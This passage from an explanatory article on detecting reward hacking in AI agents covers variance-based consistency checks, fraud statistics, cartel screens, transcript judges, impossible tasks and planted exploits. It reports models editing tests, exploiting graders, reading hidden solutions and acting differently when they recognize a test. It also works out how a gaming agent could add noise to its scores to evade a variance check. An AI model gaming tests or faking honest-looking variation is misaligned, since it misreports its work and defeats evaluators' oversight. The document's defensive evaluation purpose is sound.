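The base rate also depends on the definition of cheating. AISI counts all attempts, including failed ones, whereas CAISI counts only successes. A failed attempt doesn't produce a steady high score, so an evaluator who examines only high-scoring agents should use the rate of cheating among successful runs, which can be much higher than the rate among all runs.

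*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives both rates from an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. Cheated passes therefore made up 15.4% of all runs and 37.1% of passes. In CAISI's records on Cybench, a set of similar challenges, cheated passes made up 0.3% of all runs. CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 using an online solution, one of o3 doing so, and none for any other model. Newer models and a more thorough audit could both have contributed to the difference between the two results.

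How evaluators treat cheating can change a result more than twentyfold. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model tested with the same scaffold.

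METR also believes that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat, and other results support this. The strictest warning Kouremetis tested reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a reward-hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

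Adding a single sentence to a prompt can change how often a model cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, and the model's cheating rate in that environment fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. On peralice's full benchmark, which tempts agents to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models had tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments, so a model's average on one benchmark can be a poor base rate for a particular task.

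The rate is also hard to predict from a model's ability. AISI found no clear trend with capability, but CAISI notes that more capable models generally cheated more on benchmarks that models cannot pass honestly.

Training can make specification gaming common in a model that almost never did it before. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. The grader checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), and a loophole let the model's own code replace that function. Before training, the model gamed the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its attempts. After 200 training steps with the loophole, the rate of successful gaming on a separate set of problems was about 79%, compared with about 0% for models trained without it. In another 14% of cases, the models trained with the loophole replaced the function but also solved the problem.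 The base rate is therefore about 79% or 93%, depending on whether the evaluator counts cases where the model also solved the problem.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, and 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat did so. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

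An evaluator who catches one agent in such a network should therefore raise the base rate for its neighbors. With the likelihood ratio of 23, an alarm gives a 32% probability of gaming if the agent has no cheating neighbor and 95% if it is next to a known cheater. Because cases are not independent, screening may find almost no gaming in one network and dozens of cases in another.

### Calculating the likelihood ratio from a model

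An evaluator who has no cases of known status can still calculate a likelihood ratio by assuming how gaming changes the data. Klaassen (2014), in *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies*, did this for research fraud. He followed the practice of criminal courts, where the expert supplies the likelihood ratio, also called the evidential value, and the judge sets the prior odds.

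Klaassen applied the method to the psychology paper with 12 studies in which the control group's average fell almost exactly halfway between the low and high groups. For groups of $n$ people with averages $\bar x_1$, $\bar x_2$ and $\bar x_3$ and standard deviations $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the scaled distance from a straight line is

$$\tilde z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\bar x_1 - 2\bar x_2 + \bar x_3)}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + 4s_2^2 + s_3^2}}$$

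If the data are honest and the true effect is perfectly linear, $\tilde z$ has approximately a standard normal distribution. Klaassen assumed that fabrication makes the three averages depend on one another, so that they miss the line by less than chance would produce. Since he didn't know how strong that dependence was, he used the strength that made the published numbers most probable. Provided the dependence can be strong enough, the evidential value is

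$$V = \frac{1}{|\tilde z|}\,e^{(\tilde z^2-1)/2} \quad \text{if } |\tilde z| < 1, \qquad V = 1 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

In the paper's second study, the three groups of 20 people averaged 2.51, 2.95 and 3.35, which gives $\tilde z = -0.13$ and $V = 4.68$. All 12 studies had $V$ above 2, compared with 3 of 21 studies from other social psychology papers. Klaassen calculated a probability of about 6 in 100 million that 12 honest studies would all reach a $V$ of 2.

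Matuschek's *Fraud detection with statistics* (2015) accepts that such data can be suspicious but objects to drawing conclusions from a single experiment. The method in effect estimates a variance from one number, which is unreliable. Honest experiments produce a value of at least 2 about 25% of the time and at least 6 about 8% of the time. Matuschek considered even 6 too low a threshold for an accusation.

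The problem gets worse when an article contains several experiments, because Klaassen multiplied their values together. A likelihood ratio for a hypothesis fixed in advance averages 1 on honest data, since values below 1 balance those above it. Klaassen's measure never falls below 1, so no experiment can count in the researcher's favor. He defended this by arguing that very good science cannot compensate for bad science, but it also makes the product tend to grow with every honest experiment.

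The formula for $V$ gives a geometric mean of about 1.7 for honest data with a linear effect, so multiplying the values from 12 honest experiments would typically produce a total of several hundred. A total of 480 would raise a 2% prior probability of fabrication to 91%. Multiplying the values of the 21 comparison studies as if they came from one article gives more than 4,000. The suspect paper's total is still far higher, at more than 80 million.

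Matuschek instead adds up the squares of $\tilde z$ across experiments and applies a lower-tail chi-square test, much as Fisher did with Mendel's results. This gave the suspect paper a p-value of about 7 in a billion. The two methods disagreed about another article by the same researcher, which had nine experiments. Klaassen's method had rated it as strong evidence because two of the experiments were very close to a straight line, but the combined p-value was 0.25. Ten honest experiments have a 40% chance of including at least one in the most regular 5%.

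Small decisions by the analyst can matter as much as the choice of method. In another article, some control conditions had no predicted order. Sorting them by their averages gave a p-value of about 0.0006, keeping the published order gave 0.015, and leaving them out gave 0.03. Rounding can have an even larger effect. *Evidential Value in ANOVA Results in Favor of Fabrication* (Klaassen, 2013) used an earlier version of the method and obtained an evidential value of 56.88 for a study that reported averages to one decimal place. The value fell to 1.92 when Klaassen adjusted the averages within their rounding limits to favor the study's researchers.

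An evaluator of AI agents can avoid the ratchet in Klaassen's measure by specifying the gaming hypothesis before seeing the scores. Suppose the hypothesized exploit always passes a task, while an honest agent passes 90% of the time. Ten passes in ten runs have a probability of 1 under the exploit and 0.35 under honest work, so the likelihood ratio is 2.9. That raises the probability of gaming from 2% to about 6%. A single failure would rule out this exploit, so the evidence can also favor the agent.

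The result depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes about honest agents. If they pass only half the time, ten passes have a likelihood ratio of 1,024 and the probability of gaming rises to 95%. But the suspected agent may be better at the task than the agents used for comparison. If there is at least a 10% chance that an honest agent would pass every time, the likelihood ratio is at most 10 and the probability of gaming is at most 17%.

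## Agents that add noise to their results

A single failure rules out the hypothetical exploit that always passes. An agent that sometimes fails while gaming can therefore escape suspicion, whether its scores vary by accident, because training penalized regular results, or because it recognized a test and varied its behavior on purpose.

### Three sources of noise

Researchers have often observed agents adding noise by accident, because they cheat in only some runs. The Q\*bert network triggered its bug in only eight of 30 runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in peralice's test. By the mixture formula, cheating at that rate adds $0.22D^2$ to the variance of the scores, where $D$ is the gap between the average cheating and honest scores. An agent that cheats in a third of its runs can therefore pass a lower-tail test without trying to hide the cheating.

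Training could also produce noise. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its scores set off a consistency alarm, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up its exploit or by continuing to use it with less regular results. Training reinforces whichever earns more reward. There is little direct evidence about how models respond to such a penalty, but there is a related finding about their written reasoning. According to AI Productivity, a trade website, OpenAI found that penalizing "bad thoughts" did not necessarily stop the misbehavior and could teach models to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore plans to keep reading the reasoning for research without using it as a training signal. Developers could likewise run consistency tests without using the results in training.

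Deliberate noise has the least evidence behind it. An agent would have to recognize the test, work out that regular scores look suspicious, and vary its results to avoid suspicion. Researchers have seen models recognize tests and behave differently when they do, but the studies discussed here report no agent that varied its scores to look honest. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehavior, and that in recent incidents they left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. Rein warns that such records help only if the agent cannot tamper with them. The scores in a consistency test are also useful only if the agent cannot tamper with them.

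### The cost of looking honest

An agent that always gets full marks has to give up points to make its scores vary. Let $X$ be its score in one run, between 0 and 1, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the mean of $X^2$ is at most $m$. The variance is the mean of $X^2$ minus $m^2$, which gives

$$v \le m(1-m) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \le \frac{1+\sqrt{1-4v}}{2}$$

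The mean reaches this limit only if every score is 0 or 1. For example, if honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, then $v$ is 0.01 and the highest possible mean is 0.99. The agent would get full marks in 99% of runs and zero in the others. It would lose only one percentage point on average, but the zeros would look nothing like honest scores, and ten runs would usually include no zeros.

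The honest agent in the 100-task baseline passed 54 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 2.34. A gaming agent that could pass all 100 every time could instead fail each task independently with the same small probability. To match the honest agent's variance of 5.48, it needs a variance of 0.0548 per task, which corresponds to a pass rate of 94.2%. It gives up about six points and still scores 40 points more than the honest agent.

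The agent doesn't need to give up all six points to fake its total variance. A quarter of the honest variance is enough to escape a ten-run test half the time, and producing it would lower the agent's score by only about 1.4 points. The calculation also assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. If failures came in clusters, the agent could produce the full honest variance while losing fewer than six points.

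This example also shows why penalizing consistent scores in training is risky. Giving up the exploit would lower the agent's score by 46 points, while adding noise would lower it by about six. Unless the penalty also depended on something other than variance, training would reward adding noise much more than giving up the exploit.

Checking the variance of each task separately is more effective, but only on some tasks. If honest agents pass a task with probability $p$, their variance is $v = p(1-p)$, and a gaming agent with the same variance can have a pass rate no higher than the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. If honest agents pass 70% of the time, the limit is 70%, so the gaming agent gains nothing. If honest agents pass 10% of the time, the limit is 90%, so the gaming agent keeps most of its advantage. Evaluators who check individual tasks should therefore include many tasks that honest agents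 pass more than half the time but far from always.

### What is harder to imitate

An honest agent fails mostly on difficult tasks. The table compares the honest agent from the 100-task example, where half the tasks are easy and half are hard, with two gaming agents that have the same total variance:

| Agent | Average passes | Standard deviation | Share of failures on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
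| Honest | 54.0 | 2.34 | 98% |
| Gaming, fails at random | 94.2 | 2.34 | 50% |
| Gaming, fails only on hard tasks | 93.7 | 2.34 | 100% |

The agent that fails at random is easy to recognize. In ten runs of the benchmark, it fails easy tasks about 29 times, while the honest agent fails them ten times on average. The honest agent would fail easy tasks 29 or more times in less than one in a million sets of ten runs. It would also be strange for an agent to do worse than the honest one on easy tasks but far better on hard ones.

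An agent that can estimate difficulty would pass this check and lose only half a point more. Agents already have some of this ability, since their stated confidence helped Ma and colleagues predict which tasks they would usually solve. The check is therefore most useful on tasks that are harder than they look. An evaluator knows from honest reference agents how often such a task causes failures, but the agent being tested can judge only from the task itself. A much more capable agent might also succeed on these tasks, so the reference agents should be close in ability to the agent being tested.

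Correlations between different measures are harder to imitate because there are so many of them. Simonsohn argues that fabricating data undetectably requires understanding both the subject being studied and the effects of sampling error. Besides being negatively correlated, the fabricated T-shirt prices included too few round numbers. Real people often name prices that are multiples of five dollars, but only about 20% of the suspect prices were, which is the share expected if someone had chosen numbers at random. People who give a round price for one shirt also tend to give a round price for the other. That correlation was 0.62 when Simonsohn ran the study himself and −0.04 in the suspect data.

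The group averages in Smeesters's quiz experiment were too similar, and Simonsohn found a second sign of fabrication in the individual scores. Within each group, they were too evenly spread, with too few people getting the same score. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations were as even. The two signs were almost unrelated in the simulations, with a correlation of 0.16, so a fabricator who corrected one could easily have left the other. No simulation matched the real data on both.

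An agent's runs also produce many measures that should be correlated. Hard tasks tend to require more steps, more tool calls and more time, and failed runs may differ from successful ones in all three. An agent adding noise to ten measures would have to get the relationships between 45 pairs right. An agent that could estimate difficulty might spend longer on tasks that seemed hard, but it would also need to know how much longer an honest agent would take and how much those times vary. Checking these correlations can miss an agent that works honestly on every task and turns to an exploit only when it gets stuck, because most of its work is honest and most of its measures will therefore look normal.

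Perturbation tests make imitation even harder. If evaluators change a figure in a spreadsheet, an agent can report the new figure only by doing that part of the task. A change that only makes the task harder is a weaker test, because an agent that can estimate difficulty would know that its score should fall, though not by how much. Evaluators can make the right response harder to guess by choosing changes at random from a private set that includes some that barely affect honest agents.

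### Price-fixing screens

Economists have used unusually low variation in prices to look for companies that secretly agree on them. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) studied sellers who had rigged their bids to supply frozen perch to a US military purchasing center in Philadelphia. After the conspiracy collapsed following reports of an investigation, the average price fell by 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound, while the standard deviation rose by 263%, from 7.8 to 28.3 cents. The standard deviation of the cost of fresh perch rose by only 52%.

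According to economic theory, a cartel's prices might be steady for two reasons. Members may find it hard to coordinate a change in price. They may also pass on only part of any change in their costs, to keep customers from suspecting a cartel. In that case, economists can detect the cartel from the same steady prices that its members use to hide it from customers.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied their screen to 279 gasoline stations in and around Louisville, Kentucky, using prices from 1996 to 2002. They looked for groups of neighboring stations with high prices that varied unusually little, and found none. The standard deviation of price divided by the mean was only about 1.5 times as large at the most variable station as at the least variable, whereas it had more than quadrupled when the perch conspiracy collapsed. The Louisville stations may have been competing honestly, or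 the screen may have missed a cartel, so the screen's error rates cannot be calculated from this study.

Other screens had raised many false alarms. In the 1970s, the US Department of Justice set up a unit to investigate identical bids for government contracts, but it uncovered no conspiracies in six years. The Federal Trade Commission monitored gasoline prices for unusual increases, but these tended to be brief or to have obvious causes, such as a broken pipeline. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues were unsure whether screening was a good use of investigators' time. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari compare a screen to a casino supervisor's suspicion. An improbable event at the table may not prove that someone is cheating, but it is a good reason to watch closely.

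It is also unclear whether a cartel could evade a screen that it knew about. In slides on the same research, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor say that a screen should ideally be costly to avoid even when it is known. The 2005 paper argues that the variance screen meets this standard because a cartel would have to coordinate extra price changes to disguise itself. The paper did not test this theoretical argument, which fails if members can coordinate easily. The argument also offers little reassurance about AI agents, because an agent working alone has nobody to coordinate with. An agent that added noise to its results would mainly lose points, and it may not have to lose many.

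The perch prices suggest a check that would be harder to evade. After the conspiracy collapsed, prices began to follow costs more closely. A cartel that changed its prices at random could match the variance of a competitive market but not this connection with costs. The equivalent check for an agent is whether its scores fall when the task becomes harder.

### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that recognizes a test could undermine a consistency check more simply, by behaving honestly until the test ends. Its scores would then vary normally, but they would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

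AI models already often recognize that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models have gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

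The trend has at least one exception. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. That measure covers only what the models wrote, so the newer model may have been less suspicious or may have mentioned its suspicions less often.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during audits and concluded that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic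 gave little or no indication of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

An agent's behavior may depend more on knowing what a test measures than on knowing that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, and naming the wrong purpose had a large effect in the opposite direction.

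This only appears to conflict with peralice's result, in which one added sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. That sentence told the model that the benchmark measured agent behavior, so it also hinted at the purpose. The drop in cheating would also have reduced the variance that cheating adds to the scores, from $0.22D^2$ to $0.07D^2$. An evaluator watching for erratic scores would have seen less cause for concern, even if the model still cheated elsewhere. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws. peralice tentatively concludes that it had mainly learned to avoid cheating in environments that were recognizable as traps.

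One remedy is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that uses real conversations, stripped of identifying details, to simulate how a new model would behave after release. An evaluator could similarly repeat tasks that users have given to agents. Each run should start without memory of the others, because an agent that remembers seeing the same task many times has an obvious clue that it is in a test.

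### Whether to publish the tests

If knowing the purpose of a test changes the result, publishing detection methods could make those methods less effective. The same concern arose about research fraud. Simonsohn published his methods in detail and called for journals to require raw data, partly because the risk of detection might be the best deterrent. The economist Blattman replied in a blog post that someone who understood the method could fabricate better data. He added that fakers might be too lazy to do this. The students he caught usually were, though he acknowledged that he probably caught only the lazy ones. One reader answered that anyone able to commit convincing fraud could more easily do the real work.

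These replies are less reassuring when applied to AI agents. A model may learn about a published test from its training data without special effort, and it has no career to lose if someone catches it. Convincing fraud may also be easier for an agent than the real work. In the 100-task example, the honest agent can pass only about 10% of the hard tasks, while adding noise takes almost no skill. Deterrence could still work on developers, who have reputations to protect.

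Keeping a test secret is also risky, because outsiders cannot find its mistakes. Some published tests have contained serious ones, such as Schimmack's inverted variance ratio and Klaassen's measure that could never favor the accused. But once a test is published, people might use it carelessly. Simonsohn warned that publicly accusing an innocent researcher is among the worst outcomes. His precautions included contacting authors privately, giving them plenty of time to respond, offering to discuss the matter with a statistician they trusted, and reporting any remaining suspicions only to the bodies responsible for investigating them.

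A reasonable compromise is to publish the statistical method and its error rates but keep the tasks, disturbances and answer keys private. Critics could then check the reasoning, while an agent would still not know which tasks honest agents find unexpectedly hard or which disturbances to expect. Evaluators should also leave the purpose of the test out of the agent's instructions.

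## How consistency checks compare with other ways of finding exploits

A test for low variance needs only an agent's scores from repeated runs and an estimate of how much honest scores vary. Other methods need more, such as a trusted agent, full transcripts or control of the test environment, but researchers have measured how well many of them detect gaming by AI agents.

### Distance from a trusted policy

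In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) proposed looking for gaming by measuring how much an agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, differs from one that people have checked.

They first trained agents on flawed rewards. In one simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. It was meant to keep journeys short but was rewarded for high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

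This change was sudden, so the researchers wanted a detector that could flag it without access to the true reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, contains 74 policies from traffic and COVID-response simulations, 38 of them problematic. One researcher labeled each policy by its true reward. The detector also gets a trusted policy with acceptable but not outstanding results.

The detectors run the unknown policy and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which for a choice among separate actions is

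$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

Here $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the two policies' probabilities of action $a$. The distance is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they never choose the same action. For example, if one policy tightens, keeps or loosens COVID restrictions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the other with 10%, 80% and 10%, the distance is 0.33. The detector then takes the mean or the range of the distances over the run. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure. The table gives each detector's AUROC:

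| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
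| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one row. The good results are uncertain because the groups are so small. The first row has only 21 pairings of a problematic policy with an acceptable one, and an AUROC of 0.81 means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines precision and recall. In five of the 15 cases, that score equals what a detector would get by flagging every policy.

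Measuring how far an agent's behavior is from a trusted policy could reveal an erratic exploit that a low-variance test would miss. But an honest agent that is much better than the trusted one will also act differently. The method also requires both policies' action probabilities, which evaluators of commercial language models often cannot get.

Later work also looks for anomalies, but without a trusted policy. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a set of 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them honest, and tests how well language models find the gaming. A coding agent wrote the transcripts and engineers checked them. When GPT-5.2 judged transcripts in groups instead of one at a time, its F1 score, averaged over the gaming and honest classes, rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Increasing the number of honest transcripts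 in the group helped. This supports the idea behind consistency checks, that examining runs together reveals more than examining each one alone, although the model compared what the transcripts contained and not how much they varied.

### Reading the transcript

Language models can be good judges of single transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 cases from six public data sets and found AUROCs from 0.817 to 0.962. At the same threshold, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of honest cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2%. Among the judges that took the whole test, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two data sets of long tool-use runs, which most resemble real agents' work.

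A judge relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 runs in which agents cheated on command-line tasks and 2,352 honest runs. The agents cheated because the prompt told them to look for ways around the checks, so spontaneous cheating may look different.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) used these runs to train a small neural network that costs about a ten-thousandth as much to run as a judge. The network turns each run into a point on a sphere. Training moves two points farther apart the more labels differ between their runs. The three labels are whether the agent was rewarded, whether it cheated, and whether the prompt told it to cheat. A simple classifier then separates the cheating runs from the others.

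| Detector and input | AUC | Cheating caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, full text, 690 runs | 0.947 | 83% |
| Trained detector, full text, 442 of those runs | 0.965 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, full text, the same 442 runs | 0.951 | 71% |
| Trained detector, reasoning removed only for the test | 0.621 | 9% |
| Detector trained and tested without reasoning | 0.763 | 23% |
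| GPT-5.4 as judge, cheating runs without reasoning (Bercovich and colleagues) | 0.917 | 44% |

The AUCs of 0.947 and 0.951 are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of runs. The smaller set leaves out runs in which the agent was told to cheat but failed. The judge gave those runs a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. In the smaller set, every cheating agent had been told to cheat and no honest agent had, so both detectors' scores may partly reflect traces of the instruction. Belenky and colleagues tried to prevent this by discarding the 34% of cheating runs that still mentioned the instruction.

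The actions reveal more than the drop to 0.621 suggests, because that detector had learned to rely on reasoning. A detector trained on actions alone reached 0.763, mainly by detecting commands that inspected the checking program. The judge's 0.917 suggests that actions contain more evidence than the small network found. That figure may be too high, because the honest runs had the same average suspicion score in every condition, so the judge had probably seen them with their reasoning intact. At a 5% false-alarm rate, even this judge missed more than half of the cheating runs. A consistency check on trajectories uses even less of the evidence from each run, but it can combine evidence from many runs.

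Some exploits leave too little evidence even in a full transcript. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) recorded what happened in the surrounding test system, such as which files reached the grader. Its tool gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. A language model with only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. The researchers chose tasks that required evidence from the run itself, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

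### Tests with a known answer

Evaluators can detect reward hacking from the reward alone if they build tasks on which no honest agent could earn it. On ordinary tasks they have to examine the trajectory, which *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues is necessary for judging reward hacking in general.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

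GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 on 49%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that returned a value that passed any equality check, or that counted its calls and changed its answer on the second one. When the agents could end a task by asking for human help, the rate fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3.

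Impossible tests have a major advantage over a variance check because the honest baseline is known. An honest agent never passes, so a single pass is enough to reveal an exploit. This holds only if the altered tests really are impossible. Zhong and colleagues removed any SWE-bench task whose altered tests could be passed by the original solution or an empty one. They couldn't do the same for the 103 simpler LiveCodeBench tasks because they had no standard solutions for them. GPT-5's 2.9% pass rate on the one-off version of those tasks amounts to three passes.

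These known cases can also be used to test judges. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one undetected run, the agent had justified its cheat as "backward compatibility".

Another way to get a known answer is to plant an exploit and record its use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to TextArena, a collection of text games. The file system offered four exploits: reading a hidden solution, using a bug in the game's code, reading the opponent's instructions, and editing what the opponent sees. The software records each use automatically. The table shows the percentage of three-game sessions in which each model used an exploit at least once.

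| Model | Hidden solution | Bug | Read opponent's prompt | Edit opponent's prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
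| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |

A model's record on one exploit is a poor predictor of its record on another. The rates are also imprecise. The bug rates come from about 25 sessions per model, so GPT-5.4's observed rate of 28% is compatible with a true rate between 14% and 48%.

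In a separate experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. They often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Results could therefore vary widely across all ten games but look suspiciously steady in the later ones.

The two benchmarks gave opposite results on how difficulty affects cheating. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the games got harder, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy. A likely reason is that honest play is less rewarding in harder games, whereas Zhong and colleagues' tasks are impossible to solve honestly whatever their original difficulty, and an agent can cheat more easily on code it understands.

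Evaluators cannot use planted exploits to find flaws they did not plant. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which adds two exploits to 89 command-line tasks, acknowledges this limit. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reward hacking rates ranged from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for a Claude model. Language-model judges decided whether an agent took the shortcut, so their errors affect these rates.

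### Predicting exploits before they are common

The research group EleutherAI tried to predict which exploits a model would learn while they were still too rare to show up in its scores. The researchers trained a copy of the model, the "donor", to give cheating answers to programming problems. They then had the donor write out its reasoning and used the opening words to start the original model's reasoning. This made the original model cheat more often, so they corrected for it with importance sampling:

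$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts, and $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ cheats and 0 otherwise. The original model would write the opening $y_i$ with probability $p(y_i)$, and the donor would write it with probability $q(y_i)$. If $p(y_i)$ is one in a million and $q(y_i)$ is one in a hundred, a cheating attempt counts as only 1/10,000.

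Early in training, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that didn't mention cheating, and the donor's openings missed them. The trend was more useful. From the first five or six training steps, it predicted with an AUC of 0.90 which types of exploit would exceed a 10% rate, and by steps 12 to 14 the AUC was 1.00. Monitors for rising variance would usually react much later.

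The perfect score comes from only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not been trained to cheat. The researchers also taught the model by example instead of by reinforcement learning, and already knew which exploits to look for.

### What each method requires and misses

| Method | What it requires | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low-variance test | Repeated runs and an honest baseline | Exploits that work only sometimes |
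| Distance from a trusted policy | A trusted agent and action probabilities | Exploits that differ little from trusted behavior |
| Language-model judge | Transcripts, preferably with reasoning | Well-disguised exploits in long runs |
| Trained trajectory detector | Many labeled runs | Unfamiliar exploits and reworded reasoning |
| Impossible tasks | Tests that contradict the instructions | Cheating on the original tasks |
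| Planted exploits | Control of the environment | Every flaw that nobody planted |
| Records from the test system | Control of the test system | Flaws in what the grader counts as success |
| Early sampling | The model's weights and known exploits | Exploits nobody thought of |

### A combined procedure

An evaluator can use these methods together, starting with the scores. In an invented example, an agent has 50 tasks, each of which is to add up a folder of invoices and write a short report. A report passes if the total is right. Over ten runs of the benchmark, the agent averages 46 passes, with a variance of 1.2.

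1. Check for determinism. If identical runs are normal, the evaluator should skip the same-task test in step 3. Here the transcripts of repeated runs soon diverge, and there is no cache of stored answers.
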